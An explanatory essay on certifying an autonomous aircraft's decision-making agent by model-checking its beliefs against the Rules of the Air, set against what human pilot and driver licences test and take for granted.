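# Certifying an autonomous aircraft's decision-making agent the way human pilots are licensed

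## The proposal to examine the software that replaces the pilot

An autonomous aircraft's software makes decisions that a pilot would otherwise make, such as when to taxi, which route to accept and which way to turn when another aircraft approaches head-on. For piloted aircraft, aviation authorities certify the aircraft or its equipment once the manufacturer has given evidence that it meets safety requirements, and they license a person to act as pilot after tests, training and experience. Software that replaces the pilot falls between certification and licensing. In 2011 researchers at the University of Liverpool proposed examining that software directly, by checking its decisions against rules that licensed pilots have to follow.

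### The gap between the aircraft's certificate and the pilot's licence

The maker of a conventional aircraft shows that the airframe and its systems conform to an airworthiness code, and the regulator issues a type certificate. The maker doesn't have to prove anything about the pilot, because everyone assumes that a suitably qualified crew will fly the aircraft. In *Formal Methods for the Certification of Autonomous Unmanned Aircraft Systems*, Webster, Fisher and colleagues ask what happens to that assumption when software does the crew's job. The pilot's licence no longer covers the decisions, because no pilot makes them, and the aircraft's certificate doesn't cover them either, since the certifying engineers never had to examine a pilot's decisions.

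Patchett, Jump and Fisher (2015), in *Safety and Certification of Unmanned Air Systems*, distinguish an aircraft that is "safe to fly" from one that is "flown safely", and explain why the engineering methods used to establish the first do not extend to the second. Airworthiness engineers require worse failures to be less likely. A minor failure must occur less than once in a thousand flight hours, and a catastrophic one less than once in a billion. To find possible failures, they go through the aircraft's functions and ask whether a system might act when it should not, fail to act when it should, or act incorrectly. Engineers can answer these questions for a fuel pump, but for a decision about whether to divert around bad weather, they can't do so until somebody specifies the right decision. Nobody needs to specify it for a piloted aircraft, because the analysis does not formally include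 the pilot.

Donald Costello's 2020 dissertation, *Certifying an Autonomous System to Complete Tasks Currently Reserved for Qualified Pilots*, describes the same gap in the US Navy as in British civil aviation. Navy engineers clear an aircraft as safe on the assumption that a qualified pilot will use it, but the pilot's own qualification is largely a matter of trust. A commanding officer who declares a pilot fully qualified is trusting that pilot's judgment in failures, surprises and other situations outside normal operation. It is hard to see what the officer would be trusting if the pilot were a program that nobody had examined.

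In 2011 no regulator had settled how to certify the software that replaces the pilot. In its guidance, the UK Civil Aviation Authority asked that an unmanned aircraft be no less safe than a manned one, be able to comply with existing aviation rules, and need no special treatment from air traffic control or other airspace users. In *Certification of a Civil UAS*, a companion paper from the same year, Cameron, Webster and colleagues describe an impasse in which manufacturers wanted a standard before they built anything, and regulators wanted to see a working aircraft before they wrote the standard. They expected regulators to eventually apply existing rules to whatever a piloted aircraft would also have, and new rules to whatever replaces the pilot. The Liverpool proposal suggests what evidence a manufacturer might present under those new rules.

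### The argument and its weak points

The argument of Webster and colleagues has five steps, though they do not number them:

1. The airframe and the automatic flight control system already have established routes to approval.
2. The main new thing in an autonomous aircraft is therefore the software agent that takes the decisions.
3. A pilot must decide in accordance with the Rules of the Air, the legal rules on right of way, clearances, heights and separation.
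4. An analyst can check an agent's decisions against those same rules.
5. An agent that passes the check therefore supplies evidence of human equivalence, the claim that it decides as a competent licensed pilot should.

Premises 1 and 3 are factual. Premise 1 needs a small reservation, because the existing codes were written for aircraft that carry passengers and crew. Patchett and colleagues point out that a designer might reasonably build an unmanned aircraft to crash safely, which fits awkwardly with a code about keeping passengers airborne or landing them safely. But nobody disputes that regulators know how to approve a wing or an autopilot.

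Premise 2 is open to dispute. Webster and colleagues qualify it themselves, calling the agent and its supporting systems "the main, and possibly the only" difference from a piloted aircraft. Cameron and colleagues give reasons to doubt that it is the only one. Removing the pilot from the cockpit also removes the pilot's senses, which they describe as a complex and adaptable set of sensors, and leaves the human operator dependent on a data link that can fail. Some of what replaces a pilot is therefore sensing and communication, which an examination of decisions alone will miss.

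Whether premise 4 is true depends on how many rules it is meant to cover. The group checked decisions against three rules in 2011, and by 2014 against 23 formal requirements drawn partly from the rules and partly from interviews with experts, so an analyst can check some decisions against some rules. But the full UK rules ran to about 15,000 words, and Webster and colleagues concede that the text is imprecise and ambiguous. Some rules depend on what is likely, or on what the other pilot intends. It is still unclear how much of the rulebook could be translated into logic without losing its meaning.

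Most of the disagreement belongs at premise 5, as a change of wording between two versions of the work shows. In an earlier technical report, *Model Checking and the Certification of Autonomous Unmanned Aircraft Systems*, Webster, Fisher and colleagues wrote that certification should show the agent making the decisions a human pilot "would" make. The conference paper changes "would" to "should". Finding out what pilots would do requires studying their behaviour, lapses included, and the researchers regard the analysis of human behaviour as very difficult in general. Establishing what pilots should do requires a written standard, which the Rules of the Air provide. The check therefore compares the agent with the rulebook instead of with a pilot, and is evidence of human equivalence only so far as the rulebook captures what a competent pilot does.

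How large a step that is depends on what "equivalence" means. In the UK guidance, as Cameron and colleagues report it, equivalence meant the ability to comply with existing aviation rules, so premise 5 is close to a definition. But Cameron and colleagues also wanted to meet a more demanding standard, by mapping a human pilot's actions and reactions before, during and after a flight and then showing that the software behaves as a pilot is expected to. They judged the whole task too big for their project and settled for a proof of concept built around collision avoidance. The formal check against the rules tests equivalence only in the narrower sense. A human candidate who had passed only the air law exam would be in a comparable position, with a real qualification but not a licence.

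Examining the software has one advantage over testing a conventional aircraft with human pilots. Patchett and colleagues observe that manufacturers' test pilots are highly trained and highly motivated, so their decision-making may not represent that of the airline pilot flying on a given day. An examiner who checks the decision-making software is checking the same program that will fly the aircraft, provided that nobody alters it afterwards.

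*Towards a Framework for Certification of Reliable Autonomous Systems* (Fisher, Mascardi and colleagues, 2020) later used the licence more cautiously, as a source of requirements. It proposes finding out what licensing assesses in a person, including matters well beyond the rules, and working out how one might assess each of those things in software. This version needs only a weaker form of premise 5, that whatever a regulator tests in a pilot is probably worth testing in the pilot's replacement.

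### Where the agent sits in the aircraft

The proposal depends on putting the aircraft's decision-making in one program, because there would be nothing compact to examine if it were scattered through the control system. The Liverpool group named this program the Executive. It is a BDI agent, which means it chooses actions from explicitly stored beliefs, desires and intentions. A belief is a stored statement about the world, such as "the altitude is 1,000 feet". A desire, or goal, is something the agent is to bring about, such as completing the mission. An intention is a course of action the agent has committed to in pursuit of a goal.

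The vocabulary is a metaphor, and Webster, Cameron and colleagues say explicitly in their fuller 2014 paper, *Generating Certification Evidence for Autonomous Unmanned Aircraft Using Model Checking and Simulation*, that they attribute no human mental life to the program. The metaphor lets them draw distinctions that an ordinary control program would blur. For a BDI agent, "the aircraft is taxiing", "the agent believes that the aircraft is taxiing" and "the agent intends to taxi" are three separate statements, and an analyst can ask about each.

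The Executive decides what to do, and a conventional flight control system below it works out how to adjust the engine and control surfaces to do it. In the simulated flight that Cameron and colleagues describe, from Aberporth in Wales to Sumburgh in Shetland, the Executive sends the destination to a separate route-finding program, the Planner, which calculates a shortest path through the navigation points on its map and returns a list of waypoints. The Executive then accepts or rejects the route. If its beliefs rank separation above time, it should choose a slower route that keeps its distance from another aircraft over a quicker one that passes too close. It sends the accepted route to the flight control system, which compares the present heading with the heading to the next waypoint and banks the aircraft to close the difference, at a rate limited to about three degrees a second.

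Information travels up from the sensors in simplified form. A sensor might report an aircraft 541.2 feet away on a heading of 220.8 degrees at 161.3 knots. The agent could store those figures exactly, round them, or keep only the conclusion that separation is safe. Keeping only the conclusion makes the agent much easier to examine, but it also moves part of the judgment into the software that determines whether separation is safe.

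The agent's behaviour comes from its plans, which its programmers write in a language named Gwendolen. Every plan has the form *event : guard <- deeds*. The event triggers the plan, the guard is a condition that must hold at that moment, and the deeds are what the agent then does. The technical report contains a one-plan agent that shows the pattern. In words:

- **Event:** the agent acquires the goal of requesting taxi clearance.
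- **Guard:** the agent has not already sent air traffic control such a request.
- **Deeds:** the agent sends air traffic control a message requesting clearance to taxi.

Without the guard, the agent could repeat its request every time the goal came up. The Executive in the 2011 conference paper has 44 plans. An analyst can read each of them in the same way and say why the agent acted as it did, which is much of the approach's appeal. Michael Fisher, a member of the group, has told general readers that attention should shift from the decisions robots could make to how they make them.

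The examination that the Liverpool group proposed is possible only if the aircraft's designers included a decision-making component that represents its reasoning explicitly. Fisher and colleagues say that an analyst can then verify the agent's priorities. Otherwise, the examiner has to put the system through scenarios and watch what it does, which is closer to an ordinary driving test.

### How a model checker examines the agent

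Model checking automatically explores every possible run of a program or model to see whether a property always holds. A property is a requirement written in logic so that the checker can test it. In simulation, by contrast, engineers fly a virtual aircraft through many scenarios and look at the results, but they may miss a dangerous scenario no matter how many they try.

The checker begins at the program's starting state and tests whether the property holds there. If it does, the checker moves to the next state and tests again. Eventually it reaches a state from which more than one thing could happen. For example, when the agent queries its collision sensor, the sensor may or may not report an approaching aircraft. A simulation would follow only one of these branches, but the model checker follows one to its end, then goes back and follows the other. If it finds a state where the property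 fails, it stops and prints the sequence of steps that led there, so that a programmer can trace the fault. If it exhausts the branches without finding a failure, the property holds for every run.

"Every run" means every run allowed by the environment model, the simplified account of sensors, traffic and the physical world in which the analyst checks the agent. A sensor with a single yes-or-no signal can double the number of runs each time the agent reads it, so ten readings could give 1,024 runs and twenty could give more than a million. This growth, called state-space explosion, is the main practical limit on the method and is why the group wanted the deciding agent to be small and separate from the continuous mathematics of flight.

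For the Executive, the group used Agent JPF, a checker built on NASA's Java PathFinder. It examines the agent program itself, whereas many model checkers examine a separately written description of the program. This removes the risk that the description doesn't match the code, but the checker still relies on a description of the environment.

Properties need a language that can speak about time and about what the agent believes. Temporal logic, which is logic with operators for time, supplies the symbols □ and ◇, and the group adds B for belief:

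- **□ means "always".** □ ¬collision means that at every moment from now on there is no collision (¬ means "not").
- **◇ means "eventually".** ◇ landed means that at some moment, now or later, the aircraft has landed.
- **B means "the agent believes".** B landed means that the agent believes the aircraft has landed, whether or not it has.

Analysts combine the symbols to write requirements. An invented example is □(B lowFuel → ◇ B diverting), where the arrow means "implies". It requires that whenever the agent believes fuel is low, it will at some point believe it is diverting. ◇ sets no deadline, so an agent that diverted an hour later would satisfy the requirement. The formula also covers only beliefs, so if a faulty gauge leads the agent to believe the tanks are full, the agent satisfies the requirement while running out of fuel.

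The position of □ matters too. The formula □(taxiing → lightsOn) requires the lights to be on whenever the aircraft is taxiing, whereas taxiing → □ lightsOn requires an aircraft that is taxiing now to keep its lights on for ever. A model checker will test either formula equally thoroughly, but it cannot determine which one the analyst meant.

### What the authors do not claim

In the 2011 paper, Webster and colleagues say the main limit is that a successful check against the Rules of the Air is not enough by itself for a regulator to certify the aircraft. It is one piece of evidence alongside whatever else the manufacturer can provide. They add that the conclusions are only as good as the model behind them, so someone has to validate the model, and also validate the properties against the standard of behaviour they are supposed to express.

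The group's own drafts show why that last step is needed. In the technical report, the formula for taxi clearance contains a stray "not". Read literally, it would require an agent that believes it is taxiing not to believe it has clearance. The conference paper gives the formula correctly. The error was presumably a typesetting slip that did not affect the result, but a model checker could not catch an error of this kind, because it has no other statement of the requirement to compare the formula with.

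Other limits concern the rest of the aircraft. For most of their checks, Webster and colleagues (2014) make the large assumptions that the sensors are always accurate, that the Planner produces sound routes and that the flight control system follows them faithfully. The checker establishes that the Executive will switch to its emergency phase when it believes another aircraft threatens a collision, but the Planner must then find a way round, and the check does not examine the Planner. Webster and colleagues expect engineers to certify such subsystems by other means, both separately and together. They add that Agent JPF would itself have to pass a formal assessment, known as tool qualification, before a regulator could accept its output. Patchett and colleagues, two of whom worked on the earlier papers, think it unlikely that an unmanned aircraft will ever gain certification on virtual evidence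 alone. They see such evidence as a way to show the flight-test team where to look.

The 2014 paper accepts guidance from the International Civil Aviation Organization that a remote pilot is essential for unmanned aircraft flying near other civil traffic. It assumes that a pilot sets the agent's goals and the parameters within which it acts, and that a remote pilot can override the agent and take control at any point. The agent therefore does not fully replace the pilot, who can correct its errors as long as the radio link works. If the link drops, the aircraft becomes fully autonomous, perhaps only for a short time, and the pilot can no longer override the agent. This is presumably why the paper tests a fully autonomous prototype despite assuming a pilot. It leaves for later work the question of how a pilot's involvement would change the agent and the method of checking it.

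Better models and qualified tools would ease many of these difficulties but would not answer two objections. First, much of what makes a pilot safe may be tacit skill, which a person can show in performance but cannot fully state as rules, and an analyst cannot check an agent against a requirement that nobody can write down. Second, airmanship, the sound judgment expected of a competent pilot beyond the written rules, sometimes calls for breaking a rule to keep the aircraft safe. An agent that provably never breaks a rule may therefore occasionally make a worse decision than a good pilot would.

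## What a pilot's licence tests and what it takes for granted

To license a pilot, regulators mainly require a minimum age, a medical certificate, a multiple-choice exam, a number of hours in the air and a flight with an examiner. They have only ever licensed humans, so they have never had to ask whether a candidate has common sense or wants to stay alive. An assessor who applies the same list to software will not test for these things either.

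### From the minimum age to the logbook

The US rules are a good example because they are detailed and public. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) calls its licence a pilot certificate. Applicants for the private licence, which does not allow flying for pay, must be at least 17 and able to read, speak, write and understand English, according to CFI Notebook, a reference site for flight instructors. They also need at least a third-class medical certificate, the least demanding of three grades, and must have passed the knowledge test within roughly the past two years.

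The knowledge test consists of multiple-choice questions with one correct answer each. The FAA's *Airman Certification Standards Companion Guide for Pilots* (2023) explains that the candidate then receives a report with a code for each wrong answer, and that the examiner goes over those subjects in the oral part of the practical test. A candidate who fails needs more training and an instructor's signature before trying again. The knowledge test is the part of a licence closest to a formal check against the Rules of the Air. Software may even have an advantage here, because a model checker can check it exhaustively, while a multiple-choice test only samples a candidate's knowledge.

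The rule on flying time, eCFR's *§ 61.109 Aeronautical experience* in the US government's online edition of its regulations, sets a minimum of 40 hours for a single-engine private licence. At least 20 must be with an instructor and 10 alone. Within those totals the applicant needs:

- 3 hours of cross-country training, 3 hours on instruments alone, and 3 hours at night, with ten landings and a cross-country flight of over 100 nautical miles;
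- 3 hours of preparation for the practical test, no more than two calendar months before it;
- 5 hours of solo cross-country flying, including one flight of 150 nautical miles with landings at three points;
- 3 solo take-offs and landings at an airport with a working control tower.

Only 2.5 of the 40 hours can normally come from a simulator, or 5 at a certificated training centre. A software developer would prefer to do most of the hours in simulation, because a computer can run thousands of simulated flights overnight. The preferences differ partly because a student pilot improves by flying, whereas the Liverpool group's Executive would have the same 44 plans after 40 hours as before. Its hours would serve only as evidence for the assessor. A machine-learning system that kept training might improve with experience, but the software in flight would then no longer be the software the assessor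 examined.

A commercial licence, which allows a pilot to fly for pay, has stricter requirements of the same kind. In the US, the minimum age is 18, the medical standard rises to second class, and the usual minimum is 250 flight hours, 100 of them as pilot in command. ICAO's Annex 1 sets international minimums of 40 hours for a private aeroplane licence and 200 for a commercial one, or 35 and 150 for students on approved courses. European rules require 45 hours for the private licence. These figures are rough minimums, presumably not meant to mark the exact point at which a pilot becomes safe, and they are useful because people learn to fly in broadly similar ways.

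### What the examiner marks

In the practical test the candidate answers questions and demonstrates manoeuvres. The FAA's *Airman Certification Standards* (2023) for private pilots give a tolerance for almost everything measurable:

- In a steep turn, a full circle at about 45 degrees of bank, the candidate must stay within 100 feet of the starting altitude, 10 knots of the starting airspeed and 5 degrees of the bank angle, and must roll out within 10 degrees of the original heading.
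- In slow flight the margins are 100 feet of altitude and 10 degrees of heading, and the airspeed may drift up by 10 knots but not down at all.
- On a cross-country flight the candidate must reach each checkpoint within five minutes of the estimate.
- In a landing from a forward slip, a sideways descent that loses height quickly, the wheels must touch on the chosen point or no more than 400 feet beyond it.

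A good autopilot could probably meet most of these limits, and engineers already know how to check. This part of the pilot's test overlaps with the ordinary certification of a flight control system.

The rest of the test is less like engineering. The FAA divides it into Tasks and lists the knowledge and skills for each, along with risks that the candidate must be able to identify, assess and mitigate. These include pressure from other people to make the flight, hazardous attitudes, and confirmation bias. Candidates must decide whether the weather allows them to fly and assess their own fitness to do so. The examiner must create scenarios that combine problems, such as a decision about the weather with a calculation of the aircraft's performance, and should add realistic distractions during the flight. Candidates who fail to use sound decision-making in a Task fail that Task, presumably even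 if they keep every instrument reading within limits.

The examiner needs judgment as well. If turbulence briefly sets off the stall warning during slow flight, a candidate who notices and promptly corrects has not failed. The FAA considers performance unsatisfactory when the candidate deviates continually, or fails to correct or even recognise the problem. The standards deliberately set no maximum loss of height for stall recovery, because too many things affect the loss.

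The 2023 revision also made part of the test harder to express in logic. Earlier editions described many risks as failures to act, such as "Failure to use the proper checklist for a system or equipment malfunction". The FAA found that these entries often duplicated the list of skills and gave examiners too little room to explore the candidate's understanding. The new entry is "Checklist usage for a system or equipment malfunction", and the examiner decides what to ask about it. An analyst could have turned the old entry into a formula such as □(B malfunction → ◇ B checklistComplete), but the new one has no obvious formula. The FAA gave up precise wording where it got in the way of examining judgment, which ought to worry anyone who plans to examine software only on requirements precise enough for a model checker.

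### Keeping the licence and losing it

Ratings limit a licence to the aircraft and conditions in which the pilot has demonstrated skill. For example, a pilot who is qualified to fly on instruments in single-engine aircraft but has never demonstrated that skill in a twin may fly twins only in visual conditions.

Some conditions are specific to one model. eCFR's *Part 61*, the US regulation on pilot licensing, has special rules for two small Robinson helicopters, the R-22 and the R-44. To command an R-22, a pilot needs either 200 hours in helicopters, including 50 in that model, or 10 hours of training in it and an instructor's endorsement. A flight review in an R-44, the larger of the two, does not count for the R-22. The FAA evidently does not assume that a licensed helicopter pilot's skill carries over between two similar models from the same manufacturer.

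Pilots must also keep in practice, because skill fades. To carry passengers, a US pilot needs three take-offs and landings in the previous 90 days, and every pilot needs a flight review with an instructor every 24 calendar months. A program's skill doesn't fade if nobody changes the program, so renewing a machine's approval would need a different reason, which could be that its sensors have worn or the traffic around it has changed.

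Part 61 forbids anyone to fly on a suspended or revoked licence. The threat of suspension presumably makes pilots more careful, because they want to keep flying. It wouldn't work on the Executive, which has no goal of keeping a licence, so a regulator would have to put pressure on its maker. Authorities have already done this with driverless cars. In October 2023 a robotaxi run by Cruise dragged a pedestrian 20 feet along a San Francisco street, and Cruise left the dragging out of its crash report. Bauranov recounts in *A Crash Course for Robotaxis* how the company then lost its operating permit.

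newmobility.news' *No driver, no excuse* (2026) reported that California police could pull over a driverless car for a minor offence but had no licensed human to ticket, until the state decided to fine manufacturers directly from summer 2026. Suspending an autonomous agent's licence would ground every aircraft that runs the same program, rather than a single pilot.

### Qualification by trust in the Navy

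In the US Navy, full qualification depends on the commanding officer's trust, so the test counts for less. Costello, Jewell and Xu explain in *Autonomous Flight-Test Data in Support of Safety of Flight Certification* that naval pilots, like civilian pilots, must log a minimum number of hours and show that they know the aircraft's procedures. The officer then has to judge what decisions they would make in off-nominal conditions (those outside normal operation).

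This is a more direct attempt to assess judgment than the civilian test, and is harder to transfer to software. The officer can presumably draw on everything the squadron has seen of the pilot, on the ground as well as in the air, and needs no written criteria. A manufacturer could replace the long observation with a period of supervised flying, but it couldn't easily reproduce the officer's ability to predict, from how a pilot handled one bad night, how that pilot would handle a different one.

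The Navy makes a similar distinction when it accepts new equipment. In developmental testing, trained test pilots check a system against its contract, such as whether an aircraft reaches 300 knots at 10,000 feet. In operational testing, ordinary crews use the system under realistic conditions, and the test team gives an opinion on whether it suits the mission. Costello and colleagues observe that NASA's formal work on unmanned aircraft deals with objective standards, such as keeping 1,000 feet of separation, rather than tasks of judgment. The Liverpool check also focuses mainly on objective standards, although it examines the agent's reasoning more deeply.

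### Matching the licence to software

The table sets each part of a pilot's licence beside the nearest thing an assessor could ask of software.

| Part of the licence | What it establishes about a person | Nearest counterpart for software |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum age | Presumed maturity | None; a rigorous development process is one proposed substitute |
| Medical certificate | Adequate senses and health | Inspection of sensors and computers, and self-diagnosis in flight |
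| Knowledge test | Knowledge of rules, weather and procedures | Model checking against rules in logic |
| Instruction | An instructor has watched the candidate learn | Development records and independent review |
| Logged hours | Practice in varied conditions | Simulated and real flights, as evidence only; a fixed program learns nothing from them |
| Manoeuvres within tolerances | Handling skill | Tests of the flight control system |
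| Risk management | Judgment about hazards, including unfamiliar ones | Checks of the agent's priorities for hazards that somebody has listed; none for the rest |
| Ratings | Competence in a type of aircraft or flying | Approval for a stated aircraft and stated conditions |
| Recent experience | Skill has not faded | None needed for an unchanged program |
| Periodic review | Continuing competence | Re-examination after changes to the software or its surroundings |
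| Suspension | Removes a bad pilot and deters others | Grounding the fleet; deterrence works only on the company |

Several of the autonomous agent's counterparts to the human licensing requirements are at least as good as the originals. The two serious gaps are maturity and the ability to judge hazards that nobody has listed. Human licensing relies on these two qualities more than any others, although it measures them the least.

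### Why a short test is enough for a person

A test flight provides almost no statistical evidence that a pilot is safe. If accidents happen at a constant average rate of λ per hour, the chance of flying n hours without one is e^(−λn). This chance falls to 5 per cent when λ is about 3/n, so n hours without an accident rule out, with 95 per cent confidence, only rates higher than that. For a 90-minute flight, the limit is two accidents an hour. A pilot who crashed once an hour on average would still complete the flight without an accident more than one time in five. To show with the same confidence that catastrophic failures are no more frequent than the airworthiness engineers' limit of one in a billion hours, somebody would have to fly three billion hours without one.

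Cars have the same problem, which is the subject of *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 paper quoted in *AI vs. Human Drivers*. By Bauranov's figures, the US had about 1.1 road deaths per 100 million miles in 2025, so a driverless fleet would need to drive around 270 million miles without a death to show that it was no worse. By February 2026 the robotaxi company Waymo had driven 200 million miles with two deaths. This raw rate is somewhat better than that of human drivers, as Bauranov says, but with only two deaths, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 0.1 to 3.6 per 100 million miles.

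An examiner can be confident in passing a pilot after a single flight mostly because of what the examiner already knows about people. The candidate has spent at least 17 years learning that objects fall, that engines stop without fuel and that other people make mistakes. The candidate is also on board and wants to survive, so the examiner doesn't need to test whether they would deliberately fly into a hillside. Human abilities also carry over between situations, so someone who reads the weather sensibly in one scenario will probably do so in the next.

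The standards clearly depend on this last assumption. They list twelve aircraft systems, from the landing gear to the oxygen supply, but require the examiner to ask about only three. That is reasonable for a person, who is unlikely to have studied only those three. It would be a poor way to examine a BDI agent, because its plans for low fuel and icing are separate pieces of code, and the first can be perfect while the second is missing. Model checking suits the agent much better because it covers all the plans. But if the analyst's environment model doesn't include ice, model checking will not reveal that the agent has no plan for it, whereas an examiner can expect a human pilot to at least notice that something is wrong.

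### Koopman's objection: the other half of the driving licence

Philip Koopman, a software safety engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, made a related argument about cars in 2016. He said that passing the road test is only half of what a licence requires, and the other half is being 16. He was replying to people who thought that a road test good enough for a 16-year-old should be good enough for a self-driving car. A 12-year-old who drives superbly and knows every traffic rule still can't get a licence, or in the US even a permit to practise with an adult in the car.

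The age limit stands in for maturity. For Koopman, a mature driver notices when something is wrong, avoids dangerous situations and brings the car to a safe stop after a failure. Such a driver also stays off the road when unfit to drive, improvises when something strange happens, and makes allowances for other people's bad driving. The road test measures hardly any of this and was never meant to, so a machine that passes it has shown driving skill without being checked for maturity.

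Koopman accepts that age is an imperfect proxy and that software has real advantages: it doesn't drive drunk or get distracted by a phone, and a whole fleet can learn from one car's experience. But software that avoids stupid choices can still lack good judgment in unexpected situations, and Koopman suspects that automated cars are especially bad at detecting when they are in a situation they can't handle. He wants developers to argue that the technology is mature before they apply for the equivalent of a learner's permit. He suggests replacing the minimum age of 16 with a rigorous engineering process of the kind that safety standards for critical software require.

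The objection seems right about driving tests, but it is weaker against a pilot's test, which examines some of the things on Koopman's list. Candidates must assess their own fitness, explain when they would divert, and know when to declare an emergency. Still, an examiner believes a sensible answer partly because a human gave it. A program could contain only the right answers to all the usual questions.

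Koopman's substitute also has a weakness. A rigorous process is good evidence that the software does what its designers specified and that they looked hard for mistakes. It is much weaker evidence that the software will improvise well in situations the specification doesn't cover, which was a large part of what maturity meant. Age works as a proxy for maturity because most people acquire these abilities together as they grow up. Nobody has shown that carefully documented software also tends to improvise well.

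### The case for giving machines a driving test

An article from the World Economic Forum (2018) argues that because governments test cars as machines and people as drivers, a car that drives itself should pass both kinds of test. The Liverpool group found the same gap between certificate and licence in aviation.

Michael Sivak and Brandon Schoettle of the University of Michigan had already proposed a licensing test for self-driving vehicles in 2015, as Degroat (2015) reports in *Driver's licenses for self-driving cars?*. They pointed out that sensors, maps and software differ between manufacturers, so performance on the road will vary as it does between people. They also worried about snow, flooded roads and fallen power lines. But they rejected most of the logic of graduated licensing, in which new drivers earn more freedom as they gain experience. In Sivak's view, a self-driving vehicle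 either has the hardware and software for a situation or it does not, and practice in other situations will not help. They would allow a provisional licence only if the manufacturer chose to exclude conditions such as night driving or snow until an upgraded vehicle passed the full test.

Fortune (2015) noted that machine learning could change this, and systems that learn from driving data do make Sivak's premise less certain. But if Sivak is right that competence in one situation is no evidence of competence in another, then a short test gives no evidence about the situations it leaves out, and the examiner has to test each of them separately. The premise that rules out graduated licensing also removes the main reason for trusting a brief road test. Sivak and Schoettle's proposal therefore makes most sense as a long list of separate tests, which is closer to an engineer's checklist than to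 a human driving test.

Henry Liu, who runs the University of Michigan's test centre for automated vehicles, asks for less. *Self-driving cars should be required to pass a driver's test like humans* (Krisher, 2024) reports his call for a national test that would check, for example, whether a car can turn left without a green arrow, halt at a stop sign, and detect and yield to a small pedestrian. Liu grants that no test can prevent all crashes. The test is meant to keep the worst performers off the road, and any company confident enough to deploy its cars on a large scale should find it easy. Koopman's objection does not apply to this proposal, because a test can usefully fail bad candidates without proving that those who pass are safe. Liu's colleagues at the centre describe a two-part method in The Hill, with the "Driver's Licensing Test" as one part, so they evidently don't think the test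 is enough alone either.

Liu also hopes that a test would reassure the public. Pfotenhauer, Wentland and colleagues suggest in *Driver's licenses for autonomous systems* (*Science Robotics*, 2026) that familiar routines such as driving exams may build trust in autonomous systems better than technical checklists do. This is plausible because most adults are familiar with driving tests, while very few have read a safety case. The safety documents that American companies publish voluntarily have not helped. Axios' *How safe is safe enough?* (2025) found that they vary in rigour and that some read like marketing brochures. An independent examiner who can publicly fail a car would be an improvement.

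But public trust is useful only if the vehicle deserves it, and a familiar exam could mislead people about that. When people hear that someone has passed a driving test, they assume, from what they know about human beings, that the driver will also slow down for a child chasing a ball or stop if the road looks wrong. Many will probably assume the same of a car or an aircraft that passes the same test, although nobody has tested whether it holds. The more closely the exam resembles a human one, the easier this mistake becomes. A regulator could reduce the danger by printing on the licence what the examiner did not test, but few passengers may read it.

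A trial in Berlin in June 2026 tested whether such an exam works. According to *Germany just gave self-driving cars their first real exam* (Komarov, 2026), a research vehicle from the Technical University of Munich drove a real city route three times while three independent teams from TÜV, Germany's technical inspection organisations, assessed the test method rather than the car. Flight examiners have had decades to learn what a good steep turn looks like, and they judge candidates much like themselves. Examiners of machines have neither advantage, so a regulator needs to know whether different examiners would reach the same verdict on the same drive before it gives their verdicts any weight.

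## Choosing the rules and writing them in logic

Before a model checker can examine the agent, an assessor has to decide which Rules of the Air to test and write each one as a formula. The checker tests exactly what the assessor wrote, so a wrong formula can produce a wrong result. Some of the Liverpool group's published formulas would pass an agent that breaks the rule, and at least one would fail an agent that follows it, even though the group began with some of the easiest rules.

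### Which rules, and from which text

Webster and colleagues picked their three rules in 2011 from the UK rulebook. They wanted clear rules that mattered on a simple flight, and that covered two abilities an unmanned aircraft would need, avoiding other aircraft and asking a human for permission. They left out rules about specific heights and distances because their model contained none. They also deliberately included two rules that might conflict. Slightly shortened, their choices were:

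- **Head-on rule:** when two aircraft approach each other head-on, or nearly so, and there is danger of collision, each must turn right.
- **Aerodrome rule:** an aircraft near an aerodrome must make all its turns to the left unless told otherwise.
- **Clearance rule:** an aircraft must not taxi at an aerodrome without permission.

This was a sensible way to start a feasibility study, but the researchers chose these rules partly because they were easy to translate into logic, so success with them is weak evidence about the others. An assessor approving a real aircraft would have to list every rule that applies to its flights and explain why any were left untested.

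That list is currently hard to draw up. The UK's rules now come mainly from UK SERA, a regulation inherited from the EU, so the 2011 formulas are translations of an older text. The Law Commission's consultation paper *Aviation autonomy* (2024) explains that the drafters of the current rules assumed a human pilot on board, who can look out of the window, talk to air traffic control and exchange hand signals with people on the ground. UK regulations therefore apply the rules to unmanned aircraft only "as appropriate", and the Civil Aviation Authority decides which ones apply to each operation.

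The Commission, which reviews the law of England and Wales, finds this workable for now in its final report, *Aviation Autonomy* (2026). This is partly because the Authority controls which rules apply, and because experience can inform a fuller set later. The Commission also doesn't expect fully autonomous flight in the medium term, and many of the deeper problems with the rules arise from such flight. It thinks some rules would translate fairly easily to automated systems, but that many depend on human judgment, a pilot's discretion or voice communication and are incompatible with full autonomy as they stand. It recommends a forum of regulators, industry and other airspace users to work out how to apply or change them. Until somebody does that work, an assessor can't get a complete exam syllabus for an autonomous aircraft from the law.

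### From English to logic and back

The Liverpool group wrote each of the three rules in logic twice. One version was for a simple model of the control system, which they checked with a standard tool called SPIN. The other was for the Executive, and is about what the agent believes. The Executive's version of the head-on rule is:

□(B objectIsApproaching → B direction(right))

In English, the formula requires that whenever the agent believes an object is approaching, it also believes that its own direction is to the right. The formula omits "head-on" and "danger of collision". In the model, the sensor unit checks the head-on condition by raising an alert only when something is approaching head-on, so a reviewer who reads only the formula will not see that part of the rule.

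The formula also leaves the agent no time to react, because its direction must already be to the right at the moment it believes that an object is approaching. The programmers met this requirement by writing the agent's plan so that, after the sensor's alert, the agent sets its direction to the right before it records the belief. This order is harmless in itself, but it means the formula applies only once the agent has responded correctly. An agent that ignored the alert and never recorded the belief would also pass, because the condition before the arrow would never be true. Logicians call this satisfying the formula vacuously. An assessor could close the gap by writing the condition in terms of the sensor's message, which arrives whatever the agent does next.

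The clearance rule comes through translation best:

□(B taxiing → B taxiClearanceGiven)

Whenever the agent believes it is taxiing, it must also believe it has clearance to taxi. But the formula does not specify where or when the agent got the clearance. If the agent never deletes the belief, clearance to taxi at Aberporth will also satisfy the formula at Sumburgh. In 2014 the group added similar formulas for lining up on the runway and taking off, but none specifically for taxiing in after landing, which the agent treats as a separate phase of flight.

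The aerodrome rule needs the symbol ∧, which means "and":

□((B changeHeading ∧ B nearAerodrome ∧ ¬B toldOtherwise) → ¬B direction(right))

If the agent believes that it should change heading and that it is near an aerodrome, and does not believe that anyone has told it otherwise, it must not believe that it is turning right. Forbidding right turns is a better translation than requiring left ones, since the rule doesn't oblige anyone to turn. "Told otherwise" covers the traffic pattern, ground signals and controller instructions, which the researchers combined to keep the model simple. As a result, if a controller tells the aircraft to turn right, the formula stops applying, and the agent could turn left without violating it.

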